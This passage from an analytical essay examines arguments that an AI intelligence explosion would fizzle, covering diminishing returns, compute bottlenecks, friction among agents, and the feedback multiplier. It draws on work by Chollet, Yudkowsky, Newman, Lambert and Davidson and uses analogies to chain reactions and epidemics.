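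François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, suggested a much lower limit in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that if the brain alone determined how well someone solves problems, people with exceptionally high IQs would have taken over the world. He concluded that a person's surroundings limit what intelligence can achieve.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the explosion hypothesis, answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He pointed out that all human brains have nearly the same size and design, so comparing people tells us little about what another design could do. Humans have built rockets, for example, which even the cleverest chimpanzees have never done. His argument refutes Chollet's estimate of the ceiling but doesn't provide a better one.

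### Returns diminish

In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) modeled a scientific field with 100 possible discoveries. Each had a random value and required a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one at a time, and each chose the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that would fit in one career. On average over 100 runs, the first researcher contributed 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246.

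He then imagined an AI that uses each discovery to make the next one faster, but each discovery is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. For example, if the first discovery is worth 100 points and each later one is worth 80 per cent of its predecessor, the total can never exceed 500. The AI's speed depends on that total, so it levels off too, and because the discoveries keep getting smaller, progress falls towards zero.

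The mathematics is correct, but the ceiling of 500 comes from the assumption that values shrink by a fixed fraction. Chollet acknowledged that he had no data, and that growth could be exponential for a while if there were enough big discoveries to make.

Returns can diminish more gradually. Suppose the nth discovery is worth 100/√n points, so the first is worth 100, the fourth 50 and the hundredth 10. Doubling the total then takes about four times as many discoveries, and by then each new one is worth half as much. Whether the loop fizzles depends on how much the extra knowledge speeds up research.

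| Discoveries per year after knowledge doubles | Points gained per year | E | Growth in knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | Unchanged | 0 | Linear |
| 4 times as many | Doubled | 1 | Exponential |
| 8 times as many | Quadrupled | 2 | Accelerating |

Returns diminish equally fast in all three rows. The argument from diminishing returns holds only if they diminish fast enough to outweigh the feedback, so it requires estimates of both how fast returns diminish and how strong the feedback is.

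In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Steve Newman gives the example of a factory that spends $10 million a year making widgets and pays $5 million to develop a process that is 3 per cent more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself and cannot fund a rapid loop.

This is a good argument for a factory of that size. But if a company spends $500 million a year on widgets, the same process saves $15 million a year and pays for itself in four months. A loop that is weak in a small firm can therefore be strong in a large one. Newman notes that even Apple and Google eventually reach the limits of their markets, but that is a separate argument about a ceiling on growth.

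For AI research after full automation, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* compares the two forces. Its central estimate is that doubling the research input produces 1.2 doublings of software efficiency, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Progress accelerates if the true figure is above 1, and diminishing returns slow it if the figure is below 1. The paper puts the chance of acceleration at about 60 per cent.

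### One step cannot be sped up

Chollet's 2017 essay claimed that if one part of a system improves itself, other parts will inevitably become bottlenecks. Amdahl's law supports this claim, but the size of the effect depends on how much of the work those other parts account for and whether people can work around them.

Yudkowsky guessed that AI progress might speed up only 50-fold if researchers could think 1,000 times as fast, and at most fivefold if their computers were 1,000 times as fast. If the speed-up from computers were exactly fivefold, computing would account for about 80 per cent of the time. Faster thinking could then shorten only the other 20 per cent, which would speed up progress by a factor of at most 1.25. To get anywhere near 50, researchers would have to change their methods and use thought in place of computing power, which Yudkowsky expects them to do by choosing smaller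 experiments.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* offers a test for people who think that faster researchers would hardly help. If they also think that much slower researchers would badly harm a company, they need to explain the difference. A low elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and computing power could explain it. If the two are equally important and σ is 0.5, cutting labour to a tenth reduces output by 82 per cent, while ten times as much labour raises it by only 82 per cent. If σ is 1, the same changes divide or multiply output by 3.2. The test is useful because it makes people say which case they have in mind, but it doesn't refute the bottleneck argument.

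Epoch AI has argued that a shortage of computing power would end an acceleration driven by software. Its argument relies partly on evidence from other industries, where complements are common. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI admitting that it knows of no good estimate for AI research. The evidence makes a bottleneck plausible but does not show how much growth would come first.

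### Friction in the loop

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, makes a more detailed case in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He accepts that AI already helps build AI but expects progress to look more linear than exponential. One reason is that AI agents do well when they have a single score to improve, but the best researchers have to make many ideas work together. Another is that people control the budgets, and companies are unlikely to let AI spend billions of dollars on its own experiments.

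He also doubts that a company could make good use of thousands of agents. A researcher can direct three or four, and some people can direct 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to have similar ideas. Suppose each agent picks an idea at random from the same list of 100. A hundred agents will pick about 63 different ideas, and a thousand will pick all 100, so the last 900 add only 37. But a better model might have a longer list, so this overlap limits the value of extra copies more than the value of improving the model.

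Yudkowsky mentions a chess game that illustrates the same problem with people. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online. Yudkowsky blames the crowd's loss on the slowness of human speech and expects AI systems to share information much better. They probably can, but faster communication doesn't help much if they all have the same idea.

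Lambert lists three conditions for a runaway loop. One of them, that the loop must not lose efficiency, is stricter than necessary. If friction wastes 30 per cent of every improvement, growth is slower, but E stays the same because the same share is lost at every level. Friction would turn exponential growth into linear growth only if the share of each improvement that survives halved every time the level doubled. Lambert expects losses to increase as companies add agents and computing power, but he doesn't estimate how fast.

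According to a reply on Interconnects to an earlier version of the budget argument, successful AI researchers would save more computing power than they use. Suppose running them takes 10 per cent of a company's chips. If they get 20 per cent more work out of the other 90 per cent, the company gains 8 per cent overall. If they get only 10 per cent more, it loses 1 per cent. The reply holds if the AI researchers are already productive enough, which is the point in dispute.

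Progress at Anthropic on well-defined tasks has since roughly doubled in speed, according to METR, so friction has not yet kept the loop's effect small on the tasks METR can measure. The speedup does not refute Lambert, who expected AI to do well at narrow tasks.

### No acceleration is visible

If a loop is getting stronger, growth should speed up, so steady growth is some evidence that the loop isn't getting stronger. That evidence is weaker if the data could have revealed only a large acceleration.

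Suppose sales of a product grew by an average of 30 per cent a year in one four-year period and again in the next, with individual years varying by about 10 points. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 7 points, so the true growth rate could have risen to 44 per cent without this being clear from the record. A new loop with a strength of 0.3 could cause a speed-up of about that size, which is almost half.

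Growth can also stay steady because a loop is offsetting a slowdown. Newman suggests that AI might only help researchers keep up the existing pace as improvements get harder to find. He compares this to chipmakers' use of extreme ultraviolet light, which helped prolong Moore's law without speeding it up. In that case, growth would not accelerate, but it would slow down if the loop disappeared.

Newman recommends comparing the pace of AI progress with the growth of research spending. If progress stays steady only because spending rises exponentially, the loop is not yet sustaining that progress by itself. This is a much better test than progress alone, although some of the spending may come from the loop, since better products bring in more revenue to fund it.

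His essay also shows how quickly such evidence can go out of date. When Newman wrote it, GPT-4 was a leading model, and he was fairly confident that rapid self-improvement was not about to begin. He believed that AI was only doing routine coding and helping to prepare training data. By May 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude was writing most of the company's new code, so the lack of an effect in the GPT-4 era can no longer support a forecast.

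### The loop has always existed

Chollet observed in 2017 that civilisation has long used its tools to make better tools. Robots help to build better robots, and empires use their armies to seize the resources that pay for larger armies. He saw no reason why better artificial brains should change the pattern. Newman adds that teachers train other teachers without causing a runaway rise in the quality of education, and that better chips run the software engineers use to design chips.

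These examples show that not every self-improving process explodes, but they don't show that a particular loop will stay weak. For weeks during the construction of Fermi's pile, every chain reaction in it died out. The reaction that sustained itself after workers added the last layers had the same cause.

A uranium deposit at Oklo in Gabon shows the change in the other direction. About two billion years ago, it sustained a natural chain reaction, with water slowing the neutrons. Around 3 per cent of natural uranium was then uranium-235, the type that splits most easily. Most of that has since decayed, leaving 0.7 per cent, so the same kind of deposit could not sustain a reaction today.

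The argument would hold if nothing that determines the loop's strength were about to change. Chollet tried to defend this premise by claiming that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. If he were right, faster or more numerous researchers would make little difference. Yudkowsky found the claim startling and asked whether AI progress would take just as long if researchers thought 1,000 times as fast. Progress would probably be faster, but how much faster is unknown.

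Newman argues more broadly that, since Earth still exists in its present form, no self-reinforcing process has gone completely out of control in billions of years. But nobody would be around to notice if one had destroyed the planet. A process can also stop far short of that and still be important. For example, microbes that released oxygen as waste transformed the atmosphere more than two billion years ago, and then the oxygen level stabilised.

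### The loop is too weak to matter

The argument that a loop can be ignored because it is below its threshold holds only if the loop is far below it. The climate's feedbacks have a gain of about two thirds, which is below the threshold of 1, but they roughly triple the warming from carbon dioxide.

In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson applies this to fully automated AI research. He credits Ryan Greenblatt with the point that automation would speed up progress even without an explosion. The calculator includes two effects. First, research effort would grow with the supply of computing power, which has been increasing faster than the number of human researchers. Second, better software would improve the AI researchers, and this feedback has the usual multiplier, 1/(1 − r), where r is the strength of the loop.

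Using his quick guesses for the inputs, Davidson estimates that software progress would be 3.3 times as fast as today. If software accounts for half of AI progress and computing power for the other half, AI overall would improve 2.1 times as fast.

The calculator's most important assumption may be that computing power keeps growing at its present rate. Once AI does all the research, every outside input depends on computing power, so halving its growth rate would halve both terms of the sum. Davidson's 2.1 would then drop to about 1.1, eliminating nearly all of the speed-up.

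The table uses a simplified version with invented figures. In this version, labour and computing power are equally important to software progress and currently grow at the same rate. After automation, research effort from outside the loop grows twice as fast as before.

| Loop strength | Speed of software progress | Speed of all AI progress | Speed of all AI progress if computing power grows half as fast |
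|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 times | 1.25 times | 0.6 times |
| 0.5 | 3 times | 2 times | 1 time |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 3 times | 1.5 times |

The benefit also takes time to build up. If the loop's strength is 0.7 and each round takes half a year, the feedback multiplies progress by about 2.2 after one year and 2.8 after two, approaching a limit of 3.3. The calculation treats the importance of labour as fixed, which means assuming a σ of 1 and may be too optimistic.

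Progress could also jump suddenly at the start. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that deploying AI that can do all the research would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. If the loop were below its threshold, progress would then slow down, but several years' worth of progress could come first. These estimates are judgements about systems that do not exist yet, so they deserve less weight than the basic point about the multiplier.

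### People underestimate compounding

Forecasts of an early end may also seem plausible because people find exponential growth hard to imagine. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an invented pollution index that went 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years, and asked them to predict its value five years later. If the pattern continued, the value would be about 22,000, but around two thirds of the participants predicted less than a tenth of that.

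Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele tested for a similar error during the Covid-19 pandemic. They described a country with nearly 1,000 cases and daily growth of 26 per cent. At that rate, it would have about a million cases after 30 days. Measures that reduced daily growth to 9 per cent would keep the number to about 13,000. Most participants greatly underestimated how many cases the measures would prevent.

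The way the researchers presented the problem made a large difference. Participants did better when they saw doubling times of three and eight days instead of percentages. The researchers asked others how much time the measures would gain before the country reached a million cases, and the median answer was correct, at about 50 days.

In both experiments, the correct answer assumed that growth would continue, so the results show that people are bad at compounding, but not that they are wrong to expect growth to slow. A low guess can turn out to be right because growth slows. Anyone who extended solar power's growth rate from 2013 would have forecast far too much, even with the compounding done correctly.

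### The opposite mistakes

Newman tells a deliberately absurd story about a small manufacturer that invests its profits in research. Better methods bring higher profits, which pay for more research, until the company makes everything on Earth and starts to colonise other planets. Each step is plausible, but the story leaves out how much profit each dollar of research brings in, and arguments for runaway growth often leave out the equivalent number.

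Full automation would not necessarily cause an explosion. It removes the delays and limits that people impose, but it does not make the remaining discoveries easier. If the return to research is below 1, progress would be faster but would not keep accelerating.

A third mistake is to treat a good exponential fit as proof of a loop. Suppose a gym hands out twice as many leaflets each month as the month before, and one leaflet in 200 brings in a member. New memberships then double every month too, even if no member recommends the gym to a friend. As with imported infections, changing the outside push (here, the number of leaflets) can show whether the growth comes from a loop.

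Yudkowsky comes close to this mistake in his reply to Chollet, who had claimed that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially in practice. Yudkowsky's graph of world economic output is a good answer to that claim, but output grew partly because the population did, so the graph alone does not show how strongly technology improves itself. Chollet's own evidence is no better, because he judged that physics made about as much progress from 1950 to 2000 as in the previous 50 years, and there is no agreed unit of progress in physics.

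### What makes a fizzle argument sound

The most convincing argument is a **measured gain well below the threshold**. Suppose 20 travellers bring an infection into a country, and contact tracers measure its R as 0.6, with a margin of error of 0.1. The outbreak should end after about 50 cases, including the travellers, or between 40 and 67 across that margin. The forecast could still fail if the virus mutated or people began to meet more often, so the tracers need to keep measuring. If R were 0.95 with the same margin, they could not tell whether the outbreak would end.

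The second kind is a **ceiling close to the present level**. If 85 per cent of households have a washing machine, the share can rise by less than a fifth, however fast it grew before. The ceiling must apply to the quantity being forecast. Sales of washing machines, for example, could still grow if people replaced them more often.

The third is a **bottleneck of known size**. Champagne's success brings in money that could pay for more vines, but French law restricts its production to a region of roughly 34,000 hectares, and growers have already planted nearly all of it. Sparkling wine from elsewhere cannot legally use the name. Producers can raise prices or try to get more wine from each hectare, but sales cannot grow tenfold unless the law changes.

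For AI research, the estimates of the loop's strength and of σ are still too rough to settle whether the loop will fizzle, and estimates of the ceiling differ by a factor of ten billion. A sound argument that it will fizzle may exist, but nobody has published the measurements it would require.
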